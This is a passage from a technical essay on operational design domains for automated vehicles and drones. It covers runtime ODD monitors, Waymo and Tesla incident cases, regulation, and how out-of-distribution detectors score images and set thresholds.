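An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a lower crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the overall rate 68% below that of human drivers, but the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The average across cities is therefore a poor predictor of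 the rate in any one city.

The 3/n bound also applies to Waymo's figures. The company reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, meaning it recorded none. In Los Angeles its cars drove 67.1 million miles, so the true rate is probably below 0.045 per million miles, less than a third of the human benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta they drove 8.6 million miles, which gives a bound of about 0.35, above the human benchmark of 0.22. The Atlanta record is thus compatible with driving no better than a human. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Even with no fatal crashes, 271.3 million miles would only bound the rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

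These results concern a whole system. Waymo's cars combine several sensors with planning software, and they can ask a remote human for information in unusual situations. If a camera network misses a pedestrian whom another sensor detects, no crash occurs, and the crash rate doesn't include the network's error. The mileage is good evidence that the whole system handles its usual conditions, but engineers can't use it to calculate the failure rate of one learned component.

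The system also changed while the miles were being recorded. Waymo combines miles from successive software releases because separating them would leave too little data for each. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that these constant changes make it difficult to draw definitive conclusions, since the technology may have changed since many of the miles were recorded. Waymo replies that it evaluates each release separately before deployment and uses the crash data as a later check on that process.

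The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, where California barred Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026. The cities in the analysis also get little or no snow. If Waymo extended its ODD to snow-covered roads, its 271 million miles would include almost no driving on them.

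## How to keep a system within its operating conditions

Once a system leaves its ODD, test results from inside the ODD no longer apply. Developers can guard against this with an ODD monitor, a run-time check that the stated operating conditions hold. The monitor compares the current operational domain (COD), the conditions around the system at that moment, with the ODD. If the COD falls outside the ODD, the system must respond, for example by slowing down or stopping.

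An ODD monitor checks whether the system is within its operating conditions. Dario and colleagues distinguish this from traditional safety monitoring, which focuses on safety conditions themselves. The campus shuttle's ODD monitor would react to rain of 5 mm/h even on an empty road, because the developers have no evidence of how well the shuttle drives in such rain.

### Rules that a programmer can write

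Most of the shuttle's ODD translates into simple comparisons:

| Condition | Source of the value | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Satellite navigation and a stored map | On the mapped loop |
| Speed | Wheel sensors | At most 20 km/h, or 12 km/h if rain exceeds 2 mm/h |
| Rain | Rain gauge | At most 4 mm/h |
| Light | Light sensor, checked against the clock | At least 1,000 lux |
| Air temperature | Thermometer | From 3 to 35 °C |
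| Visibility | Visibility sensor | At least 200 m |
| Sensor health | Time stamps and self-tests | Every sensor delivers valid readings on schedule |

The other rules depend on sensor health, although it is not part of the shuttle's ODD. If the rain gauge were stuck at 1 mm/h, the shuttle would pass the rain rule even in a downpour.

Engineers can verify these rules with the same classical methods as the fan routine, because a programmer wrote each rule and each input is a number with a known range. Rain has four classes: up to 2 mm/h, from 2 to 4, above 4, and no valid reading. If the tester divides the other five measured conditions into classes too, a computer can test all 1,728 combinations in seconds. The tester can then add boundary values, such as 4.0 and 4.1 mm/h.

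These tests show only that the monitor applies its rules correctly. Judging whether 4 mm/h is the right limit for the pedestrian detector requires the data and tests of the detector itself.

### A monitor for a drone that looks for people

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that the German Aerospace Center built and flew. The monitor supervises a neural network that detects people on a landing site for air taxis, because an air taxi must not begin landing while anyone is on the site. In the tests, a six-rotor drone with a downward-facing camera replaced the air taxi.

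Following EASA's guidance, the researchers wrote one set of conditions for the aircraft and a narrower one for the network:

| Condition | Aircraft | Network | Effect on the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | People look smaller from higher up |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Fast flight can blur the image |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° | A tilted camera sees people from another side |
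| Area | One airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | The background stays uniform |

The network's limits are based on the available training data and engineering judgement. The aircraft's operating conditions also include daylight and good weather, which none of the ODD monitor's four parts checks directly.

The flight controller sends the drone's position, velocity and attitude to an onboard computer. Satellite navigation gives altitude relative to a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the software subtracts the terrain height, read from a map, to get the drone's height above the ground. The monitor, written in a language designed for checking streams of data, compares speed, height and camera angle with fixed limits. It also checks whether the drone is inside its operating area, close to the edge or outside.

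A "safety switch" accepts the network's output only if the ODD monitor finds no violation and a companion out-of-distribution (OOD) detector does not flag the image. An operator on the ground sees the video, the detected people and the status of each check. The monitor also warns if the drone strays too far from its planned route or takes too long to reach the next waypoint. It issued such a warning on the way to the fourth waypoint.

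In October 2022, the team made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins. They deliberately flew some of these outside the network's limits, with heights of 10 and 80 metres, speeds of 15 m/s and a camera tilted by 45°. The team labelled a random 587 of the 6,993 images. Across these images, 74% of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. For the images taken inside the ODD, the figures rose to 96% and 87%.

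The size of this improvement depends on how much of the flying was outside the limits, and the researchers went outside them on purpose. Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins. Torens and colleagues suggest that a hovering aircraft could assess the same scene several times, which would help only if the network doesn't miss the same person each time. The monitor also wasn't connected to the autopilot, so a person had to act on its warnings.

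The height limit creates a further problem because every landing passes through the last 20 metres, where the network is outside its ODD. An air taxi descending at 2 m/s spends ten seconds there, long enough for a person to walk about 14 metres onto the landing site. The system's designers can plan for this by collecting images from lower heights, using a different sensor for the final descent, or having staff keep the site clear.

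### Conditions that the rules miss

No sensor on the shuttle can measure the friction of a patch of leaves before the wheels reach it, so the developers can instead use a condition that they can check. For example, they might close the tree-lined part of the loop from October until someone has swept it. This rule is imprecise because it closes the road on days without leaves and keeps it open if leaves fall in September.

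Other conditions can be detected, but only by a learned component. The shuttle's ODD excludes horse riders, and the rule "stop if there is a horse rider" is trivial to program, but its input comes from a neural network that detects horse riders in camera images. Classical tests of the rule cover the decision to stop but not the network's ability to recognise the horse. The network may also fail at the same time as the pedestrian detector, because both use the same camera and low sun can blind it. Detecting roadworks also takes image recognition, although a list of planned closures from the road authority would cover some of them without it.

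A monitor can also detect a change too late. Suppose the rain gauge reports an average over the past ten minutes, and a dry spell ends with steady rain of 12 mm/h. The average passes 2 mm/h after 100 seconds, when the shuttle slows from 20 to 12 km/h, and passes the shuttle's limit of 4 mm/h after 200 seconds. By then, the shuttle has driven almost 900 metres in rain three times as heavy as that limit. Averaging over one minute would cut the delay to 20 seconds but make the reading noisier.

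### A rain limit with a safety margin

Every reading also contains some error, which matters most near a boundary. Suppose the gauge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm/h. If the true rate is 4.3 mm/h, already outside the ODD, a single reading has a 16% chance of falling below 4 mm/h. A monitor that reacts only to readings above 4 mm/h will therefore miss many small violations.

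The developers can subtract a margin and have the shuttle stop at readings above 3.5 mm/h. When the true rate is exactly 4 mm/h, a reading has only about a 5% chance of being too low to stop the shuttle, and that chance falls further as the rain increases. However, the shuttle will sometimes stop unnecessarily in permitted conditions. At a true rate of 3.2 mm/h, for example, 16% of readings exceed 3.5 mm/h.

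The margin alone can also leave the shuttle stopping and starting repeatedly if it sets off again as soon as a reading falls below 3.5. Suppose the true rate stays at 3.5 for an hour and the gauge takes one independent reading a minute. About half the readings will fall on each side of the threshold, so the shuttle will switch between stopping and driving about 30 times.

To prevent this, the developers can set a lower threshold for re-entry, such as 2.6 mm/h. The shuttle then stops when a reading exceeds 3.5 and stays stopped until one falls to 2.6, so passengers lose some service in moderate rain. At a true rate of 3.5, a reading this low occurs about once every twelve hours.

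| Reading | Shuttle is driving | Shuttle has stopped for rain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.6 mm/h | Keep driving | Start again |
| Above 2.6 and up to 3.5 mm/h | Keep driving | Stay stopped |
| Above 3.5 mm/h | Stop | Stay stopped |

Torens and colleagues raise the same question for aircraft, asking whether a learned component may resume work after the monitor has switched it off. If it may not, one brief excursion outside its operating conditions can disable it for the rest of the flight, but allowing it to resume means the designers have to prevent rapid switching between the component and its backup. ASTM F3269-21, the aviation standard for this kind of architecture, leaves the thresholds and the timing of the switch to the designer.

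Such a margin covers only random error. If leaves clog the gauge, every reading is too low, and the shuttle needs a second source, such as a campus weather station, to detect the error.

### Ten seconds at 100 km/h

A car's response takes time as well. At SAE Level 3, the car alerts the driver to take over when it is about to leave its ODD. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 280 metres in ten seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, it also needs room to stop. The table uses an assumed deceleration of 4 m/s², well below that of an emergency stop.

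| Speed | Distance during ten seconds | Distance to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 139 m | 24 m | 163 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

Suppose the car's ODD requires 150 metres of visibility, and the car detects fog only once it has driven into it. If it then holds its speed for ten seconds, it drives another 280 metres outside its ODD before it begins to stop. If visibility has dropped to 50 metres, it also cannot stop within the visible distance, so it should slow down immediately. The driver has to take over in fog after paying attention to something else.

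To stay inside its ODD, the car has to predict leaving it at least 374 metres in advance. How well it can do this depends on the condition. A map shows exactly where a permitted road ends, and a clock shows how close sunset is. Rain is harder to predict, but the trend in its rate can help. If the rate is 2.5 mm/h and has been rising by 0.5 mm/h every minute, the shuttle has about two minutes before it reaches 3.5 mm/h. At 12 km/h, the shuttle can drive 400 metres in that time, perhaps far enough to reach the next stop.

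*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes training a monitor to predict from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD. The monitor could learn patterns that nobody has written down as rules, but engineers would have to gather statistical evidence for the monitor too, because it would have no written rules for them to check one by one.

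### What to do at the boundary

The safest response is not to start the trip. If the forecast shows heavy rain within the hour, the shuttle can stay at its depot, where nobody depends on it to finish a journey. A system can check its map, sensors and forecast before every trip, but these checks don't help with changes during the trip.

During a trip, the system can reduce its speed, as the shuttle does in moderate rain, or switch off a function. On the drone, the safety switch marks the network's output as untrustworthy, and the pilot sees a warning light and the number of images outside the ODD in the last 30 seconds. The pilot can still look for people in the camera image. Torens and colleagues also recommend reducing functions gradually, since a sudden loss leaves the pilot little time to react, and they suggest warning levels before the ODD's actual limit.

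Handing over to a person works only if someone is ready to take over. A Level 4 shuttle has no such person, so it has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This condition is less risky than continuing, but it still carries some risk. On the campus loop, a shuttle that stops in heavy rain mostly causes inconvenience. A car that stops in a motorway lane in fog may be hit from behind, so driving slowly to the next exit may be safer, even though the car is outside its ODD on the way.

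False alarms can cause harm. Torens and colleagues point out that an air taxi can go to another landing site if the network wrongly reports a person, but that such an error becomes dangerous when no other site is left. Any monitor that can forbid landing carries the same risk. A rain front can also take every vehicle in a fleet outside its ODD at once, and twenty stopped shuttles may block an ambulance that could have got past a single stopped shuttle.

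### Driver assistance outside its intended conditions

Road type is one of the easiest conditions to check because maps record it, but a system has to use that information. In May 2016, a Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, when the car drove into a lorry crossing the road. The car was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Tesla had designed Autopilot for roads without crossing traffic, but the car still let the driver use it on this one.

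The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, responded in 2017 by recommending that six manufacturers build in safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Five replied with the action they planned, but Tesla sent no formal reply. After a similar fatal crash at Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, Tesla told investigators that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them.

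J3016 partly supports Tesla's position, because the driver of a Level 2 system decides when it is appropriate to use it. But Level 2 features also have an ODD under J3016, and a driver who has used Autopilot on many kinds of road without trouble has little reason to think about its limits. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and added alerts and checks, including some for drivers who use automatic steering on roads other than controlled-access highways.

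### Waymo's flooded road and closed lanes

Waymo's cars have no driver to decide whether conditions are suitable. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, but responded wrongly by slowing down and driving on. Waymo reported the incident to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

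On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. This is the same kind of substitute as closing the tree-lined road in October. The restriction also keeps cars off some dry roads, but avoiding a flood no longer depends on how a car responds when it reaches the water.

Roadworks on freeways were harder to handle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix six times in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said this happened because the cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

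Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, and Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

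California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It told KQED that the reason was the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). In the latest case, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, while KQED's report places it in the following week, which fits the three incidents on 9 November. Another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic.

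Waymo's published ODD does not support describing the closure as a condition outside it. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (August 2026) includes freeways, all speed limits, all times of day, and "all rain, fog, and other conditions". The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the road. It does not mention construction closures. It covers roads and areas "accessible for ride-hailing". One could argue that a coned-off lane is not accessible, but Waymo does not make that distinction.

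The statement also allows Waymo to restrict its cars at any time, for example around certain road features or in certain weather. Waymo had introduced its flood restrictions in April, but the August statement does not list them. The public ODD therefore omits some of the limits on the cars. Waymo may also have had an internal rule about closures, which the cars would then have broken, but such a rule would not put the closure outside the stated ODD.

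If the closure was inside the ODD, a monitor that correctly enforced the stated limits would not have reacted to it. The failure lay in how the cars recognised and responded to roadworks, which they were supposed to handle. The ban then narrowed the permitted conditions. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, not just California. Excluding all freeways keeps the cars away from closed lanes and is easy to enforce with a map, but it also rules out the open lanes. Excluding only closed lanes would require the cars to recognise cones and signs.

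Waymo's other recall in November concerned police hand signals, and the company had already fixed the software when it filed the notice. The campus shuttle had the same problem with the officer at the junction. Officers directing traffic are part of ordinary city driving, so a developer could hardly exclude them from the operational design domain and still run a taxi service.

### Legal duties at the boundary

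UN Regulation No. 157 requires a car that can predict the end of its ODD, such as the end of a motorway, to alert the driver early enough that it can stop before that point if nobody takes over. At 100 km/h, with ten seconds' notice and the braking assumed above, the alert must come at least 374 metres ahead. If the event is unexpected, the car must alert the driver when it detects the event.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (Global Issues, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will have to maintain audited safety processes, conduct credible tests and present structured evidence that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). They will also have to monitor vehicles in service and equip them to store data.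 The rules take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

Since 2022, EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has required manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to set measurable limits for the ODD. The system must detect when a condition no longer holds, anticipate exits from the ODD and, at the boundary, carry out a manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition. A developer could hardly meet these requirements with a phrase like "widespread snow", which Waymo uses in California without giving a depth or an area.

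US federal recall law requires a manufacturer to report and correct a safety defect, whether or not the vehicle was inside its ODD when the defect appeared. Accordingly, Waymo's recall reports on floods and on the spring roadworks describe what the cars did wrong, and neither describes a car as having left its ODD.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a manufacturer to identify the ODD and certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving autonomously outside it. The manufacturer must also describe how a vehicle reacts after leaving the ODD. The permitted reactions include handing over to a driver or remote driver, stopping automatically, and driving on to a safe place to stop. Before deployment, most manufacturers must complete at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended ODD.

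Emergency officials can further limit where driverless cars may go while the cars are on the road. Since July 2026, manufacturers have had to certify that, within two minutes of an official's message, they will direct their cars to leave or avoid an area. A car driving at 40 km/h covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so cars already near a fire may reach it before they get the instruction.

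A system must be incapable of driving outside its ODD, and how hard this is to ensure depends on the limits the ODD sets. The shuttle's developer has to enforce limits on rain, light, temperature and visibility. Waymo's statement sets far fewer limits, mainly the edge of the service area and widespread snow or ice. Waymo's learned components therefore have to handle dense fog, heavy rain and coned-off lanes, and a monitor that checks only the stated conditions will accept all of them.

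## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how to set them

The shuttle has no sensor for a smeared lens, glare on wet asphalt or leaves over the lane markings, but all of these change the camera image. Engineers can add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which tests whether an image resembles the training data. If the training data cover the ODD, an unfamiliar image may come from outside the ODD or from a part of it that the network has not learned.

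Nearly all detectors calculate a score s(x) for each image x, with high scores for familiar images. They accept the image if s(x) is at least some threshold γ and reject it otherwise. The detectors differ in how they calculate the score.

### Brightness, saturation, entropy and edges

The simplest detectors reduce an image to a few summary figures. For runway images, Dario and colleagues used brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They calculated each figure for all the training images, fitted a smooth curve called a beta distribution to its values, and set a lower and an upper limit to cut off the extremes. The detector rejects an image if any figure is outside its limits. If each limit cuts off 1% of the training images, the eight limits together reject between 2% and 8% of them.

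This detector rejected 19% of 2,212 test images, some of which were outside the ODD. It rejected 99.8% of the same images when the researchers added slight random noise, and 95% when they added heavy simulated fog. With a moderate blur like that of frosted glass, it still rejected only 19%. Such a detector would also accept a horse rider in ordinary light, because the four figures it uses describe the image as a whole and not the objects in it.

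### Scores from the network's output

Other detectors use the network's own output. A classifier calculates a number called a logit, z, for each class, and the softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these values. Hendrycks and Gimpel published it as a baseline in 2017, on the reasoning that a network should be less sure about unfamiliar images. Liu and colleagues followed in 2020 with the energy score, which Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, write as

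s(x) = T · log Σ exp(z_c / T)

where T is a constant that engineers choose, often 1.

Suppose a network gives one image the logits 8, 2 and 1 for pedestrian, cyclist and car, and another image 3, −3 and −4. The maximum softmax probability is 99.7% for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score is about 8.0 for the first image but about 3.0 for the second, because no class matched the second image strongly. A threshold of 5 would therefore reject the second image.

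### Distance from the training images

Just before it calculates the logits, a network summarises the image as a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, its features. In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed measuring how far these features are from those of the training images. The algorithm averages the training features of each class to get a centre μ_c, and calculates one covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

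s(x) = −min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

where h(x) is the feature list of the new image. The matrix makes a deviation count for more in a feature that normally varies little. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1, another has 10, and the two are uncorrelated, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance in the first feature and only 0.25 in the second. A later version, Mahalanobis++, scales every feature list to the same length before fitting.

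The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a single cloud with the same shape as the others. The nearest-neighbour score, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this assumption. The detector stores the features of the training images, and the score is the negative distance from the new image's features to the k-th closest stored set. Storing 768 features for each of a million images takes about 3 gigabytes, and a shuttle would have to search them ten times a second.

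In Dario and colleagues' terminology, any detector that reads a network's features or logits is a monitor of the model scope, not an OOD detector. Their reason is that an odd value inside the network may come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one, and the score doesn't show which. Most of the literature still calls these methods OOD detectors.

### Reconstruction and likelihood

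Detectors based on autoencoders, such as SMIRK's, use the reconstruction error as the score. With n pixel values x_i and rebuilt values y_i, a common form is

s(x) = −(1/n) Σ (x_i − y_i)²

Hodge and colleagues report that this error is a less accurate signal for images near the edge of the training distribution, and that combining it with a Mahalanobis distance between the compressed versions helps.

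A generative model can instead estimate how probable the image itself is. One type predicts each pixel value from those before it, and the score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

s(x) = log p(x) = Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

Dola and colleagues similarly used an estimated probability to find invalid test images. Neither approach needs class labels or access to the pedestrian network, so one detector could serve every component that uses the same camera. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that generative models have sometimes rated unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones.

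### Comparing an image with words

Many recent detectors use vision-language models such as CLIP, which convert images and text into vectors so that a photograph and its description end up close together. The simplest method compares the image with the names of the known classes, applies softmax to the similarities and takes the largest value. A method called NegLabel adds "negative" labels, names of things outside the known classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, give its score as

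s(x) = K / (K + N)

where K is the sum of exp(similarity / 0.01) over the known names and N is the same sum over the negative labels.

Suppose the shuttle's known names include "cyclist" and its negative labels include "horse rider". An image has a similarity of 0.25 to "cyclist" and 0.28 to "horse rider", and all other similarities are negligible. The small constant magnifies the difference, so "horse rider" counts about 20 times as much as "cyclist". The score is 0.05, so the detector rejects the image, which it would have accepted as a cyclist without the negative label.

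### Thresholds, FPR@95 and AUROC

To set a threshold, engineers usually run the detector on familiar images that they kept out of training. With 999 such images, they can sort the scores and use the 50th lowest as the threshold. A new image from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of scoring lower and causing a false alarm. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, they would need at least 99,999 images. The guarantee assumes that the new image's score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the old scores, which fails if the old images all come from a few sunny drives.

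Researchers compare detectors at this 95% setting using FPR@95, the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. A "false positive" here is an accepted OOD input, which a safety engineer would call a missed alarm. The engineer's false-alarm rate, the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector rejects, is 5% for every detector in the comparison.

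AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random OOD image, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. It is convenient for ranking detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use.

In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) show how much this can hide. They photographed food and foreign objects in an industrial sorting machine, then tested 22 detectors on these photographs and on unrelated and artificial images. Because a real plant can rarely tolerate rejecting 5% of good items, they also report FPR@99, which uses a threshold that accepts 99% of familiar images. The table shows averages for four of the detectors.

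| Detector | AUROC | FPR@95 | FPR@99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM (relations between features in several layers) | 95.5% | 14.0% | 23.5% |
| ATS (rescales the output using earlier layers) | 89.5% | 32.3% | 42.8% |
| OpenMax (replaces the softmax step) | 91.3% | 32.0% | 71.4% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.1% | 62.3% | 81.5% |

OpenMax beats ATS on AUROC and matches it at 95%, but accepts far more foreign images at 99%. A plant that chose between them by AUROC would pick the wrong one.

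### Which methods lead

Most benchmarks use ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the in-distribution data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) standardised much of the testing. Rozumnyi and colleagues made the hardest recent test set by searching ImageNet's validation images for objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, and found 655. The table lists the best result in three studies, with separate rows for different kinds of model or test.

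| Study | Foreign images | Best method | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamang and colleagues | Plants and animals, scenes, textures | CLIP, original and adapted versions combined | 18.5% |
| Rozumnyi and colleagues | NINCO, a cleaned set of classes outside ImageNet-1k | EVA02 with Mahalanobis++ | 16.9% |
| Rozumnyi and colleagues | The 655 images, classifiers only | DINOv3 with relative Mahalanobis++ | 64.4% |
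| Rozumnyi and colleagues | The 655 images, vision-language models | SigLIP2 with negative labels | 51% |
| Krumpl and colleagues | Other foods, foreign objects, unrelated and artificial images | GRAM | 14.0% |

Tamang and colleagues compare the original and adapted versions of the image with the original and adapted versions of the class name and add up the four similarities. An image that wrongly matches the adapted version must then also match the original one to score highly. This method does best in their own comparison, but on NINCO it accepts 59.4% of foreign images, while Rozumnyi and colleagues report 16.9% with a larger network of a different kind. The choice of network can therefore matter more than the choice of score.

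A network's accuracy is a poor guide to this choice. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that networks with much higher classification accuracy, often by more than ten percentage points, did not necessarily detect foreign images better. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, did best with nearest-neighbour distance. Further training on ImageNet made it worse on three of four test sets.

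Methods based on Mahalanobis distance remain among the strongest for ordinary classifiers. They were best for six of the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, and the newer variant *MahaVar* (2026) beat 16 other detectors overall on two of three networks. For vision-language models, much of the progress comes from better negative labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 labels closely related to each known class. Using these instead of dictionary labels reduced the average FPR@95 of eight models from 74.6% to 58.6%.

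Neither family is best in every case. CLIP had no clear advantage on the images from the sorting machine. Nearly all of this work concerns classifiers, which give one answer per image, and Dario and colleagues found very few methods for object detectors like the shuttle's. The shuttle's developers would have to compare methods on their own network and images.

### Eighteen hundred alarms an hour

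A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour. At the usual 95% setting, the detector rejects 5% of familiar frames, or about 1,800 false alarms an hour. If its FPR@95 is 60%, it also accepts 60% of foreign frames. If one frame in 1,000 is foreign, the detector rejects about 14 of the 36 foreign frames in an hour, and more than 99% of its alarms are false.

A shuttle that stopped at every alarm would hardly move, so its developers might require several alarms in a row before it stops. The table is based on the assumptions that frames are independent and that a foreign object stays in view for two seconds, or 20 frames.

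| Consecutive alarms required | False alarms per hour | Chance of detecting the object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 92% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 56% |

Requiring three alarms removes 99.75% of the false ones but makes the shuttle miss the object almost half the time. The shuttle also reacts at least 0.2 seconds later, although at 20 km/h it travels only about a metre in that time.

Real frames are correlated, however. If an alarm on one familiar frame is followed by another 90% of the time, the chance of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 4%. The rule would then leave 1,458 false alarms an hour instead of 4.5.

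Correlation between frames also affects detection. If the detector flags a given horse rider in either all 20 frames or none, it detects 40% of riders under every rule in the table. The figure of over 99.9% for a single alarm was therefore as unrealistic as the 4.5 false alarms.

Engineers can also combine the scores instead of counting alarms. Hodge and colleagues describe a detector by Kaur and colleagues that examines sliding windows of a recording and combines the resulting p-values with Fisher's method. Each p-value is the chance that familiar data would look at least this unusual, and the method calculates −2 Σ log p. Three p-values of 0.1, none alarming alone, combine into one of about 0.03. However, the standard form of Fisher's method assumes independent results, and neighbouring frames are not independent, so they would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

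### Tying the threshold to the ODD

A threshold based only on familiar images fixes the false-alarm rate but not how many images from outside the ODD the detector accepts. In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) start from the ODD instead. They require that every input the detector accepts lies inside the ODD and that the network is certain about it. Engineers can check these two requirements independently. They then need evidence that the network's error rate on accepted inputs is below the permitted limit.

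Proving the requirements is difficult, so Cheng and colleagues recommend statistical tests, which need images from outside the ODD. A car maker could collect these images by first selling the sensors in a driver-assistance system, which owners use in all kinds of conditions. It could later upgrade the cars to automated driving within a narrower ODD. Engineers can measure certainty without relying on the network's own confidence by making small random changes to an image and checking the network's predictions on the altered copies.

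The shuttle's ODD excludes horse riders, so its developers could choose a threshold that rejects nearly all images of them. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% get through, they would need to test the detector on 299 independent images of riders that they had not used to choose the threshold, and it would have to reject every one. They would then measure how many permitted images the same threshold rejects. If it rejects a quarter of them, no threshold will make the detector good enough, and the developers need a better detector.

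Some ODD limits are unsuitable for out-of-distribution detection. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a system restricted to Munich, where a standard detector is unlikely to tell the city's streets from those of another German city. The system can use a map to enforce that limit. For the detector, they suggest describing the ODD by attributes with a visible meaning, such as weather or the features of pedestrians.

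Negative labels could provide a more direct link, because developers can enter the ODD's exclusions as text. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the ideal case by giving the models the correct names of the foreign objects in their 655 images. SigLIP2's FPR@95 fell from 51% to 6%. Developers can expect such a gain only for objects they think to name, so a label for horse riders would not necessarily help with someone carrying a mirror.

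Christensen and colleagues use points from both inside and outside the ODD to set the threshold, but for numerical operating conditions instead of images. Their method surrounds each recorded point inside the ODD with a region of "affinity" that fades with distance. If a known outside point has an affinity above a fixed cap, the method shrinks the regions that contribute most to it. The method then sets the threshold, which must be higher than the cap, using separate inside points and a stated limit on wrongly excluding them.

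In a test on aircraft collision avoidance, the method initially accepted 4.2% of points from an excluded region. Adding other points from that region as known outside points reduced this to 0.55%. The cap applies only at the outside points engineers supply, so an unsafe region without any may remain inside the boundary. Christensen and colleagues avoided neural OOD detectors because a learned detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

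Safety authorities such as EASA stress the need for OOD monitoring, according to Dario and colleagues. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to state measurable requirements, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". They also want the detector to detect sudden changes, such as a lighting failure, and slow ones, such as plant growth. Cheng and colleagues call for more rigour in the detector than in the network it checks, since many detectors are themselves learned components.

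For the shuttle, a measurable requirement might allow one false stop per 100 hours of driving. At 10 frames a second, that is one in 3.6 million frames. Showing with 95% confidence that the shuttle meets this requirement would take about 300 hours of driving without a false stop.

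## Why out-of-distribution detectors fail

The shuttle's developers can measure false stops by recording as much permitted driving as they need. Missed alarms are a harder problem, because an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector learns from familiar images but has to reject unfamiliar ones that perhaps nobody has photographed. Theorists have proved that no detector can do this in general, but they have found some conditions under which it is possible.

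### Learning from familiar images alone

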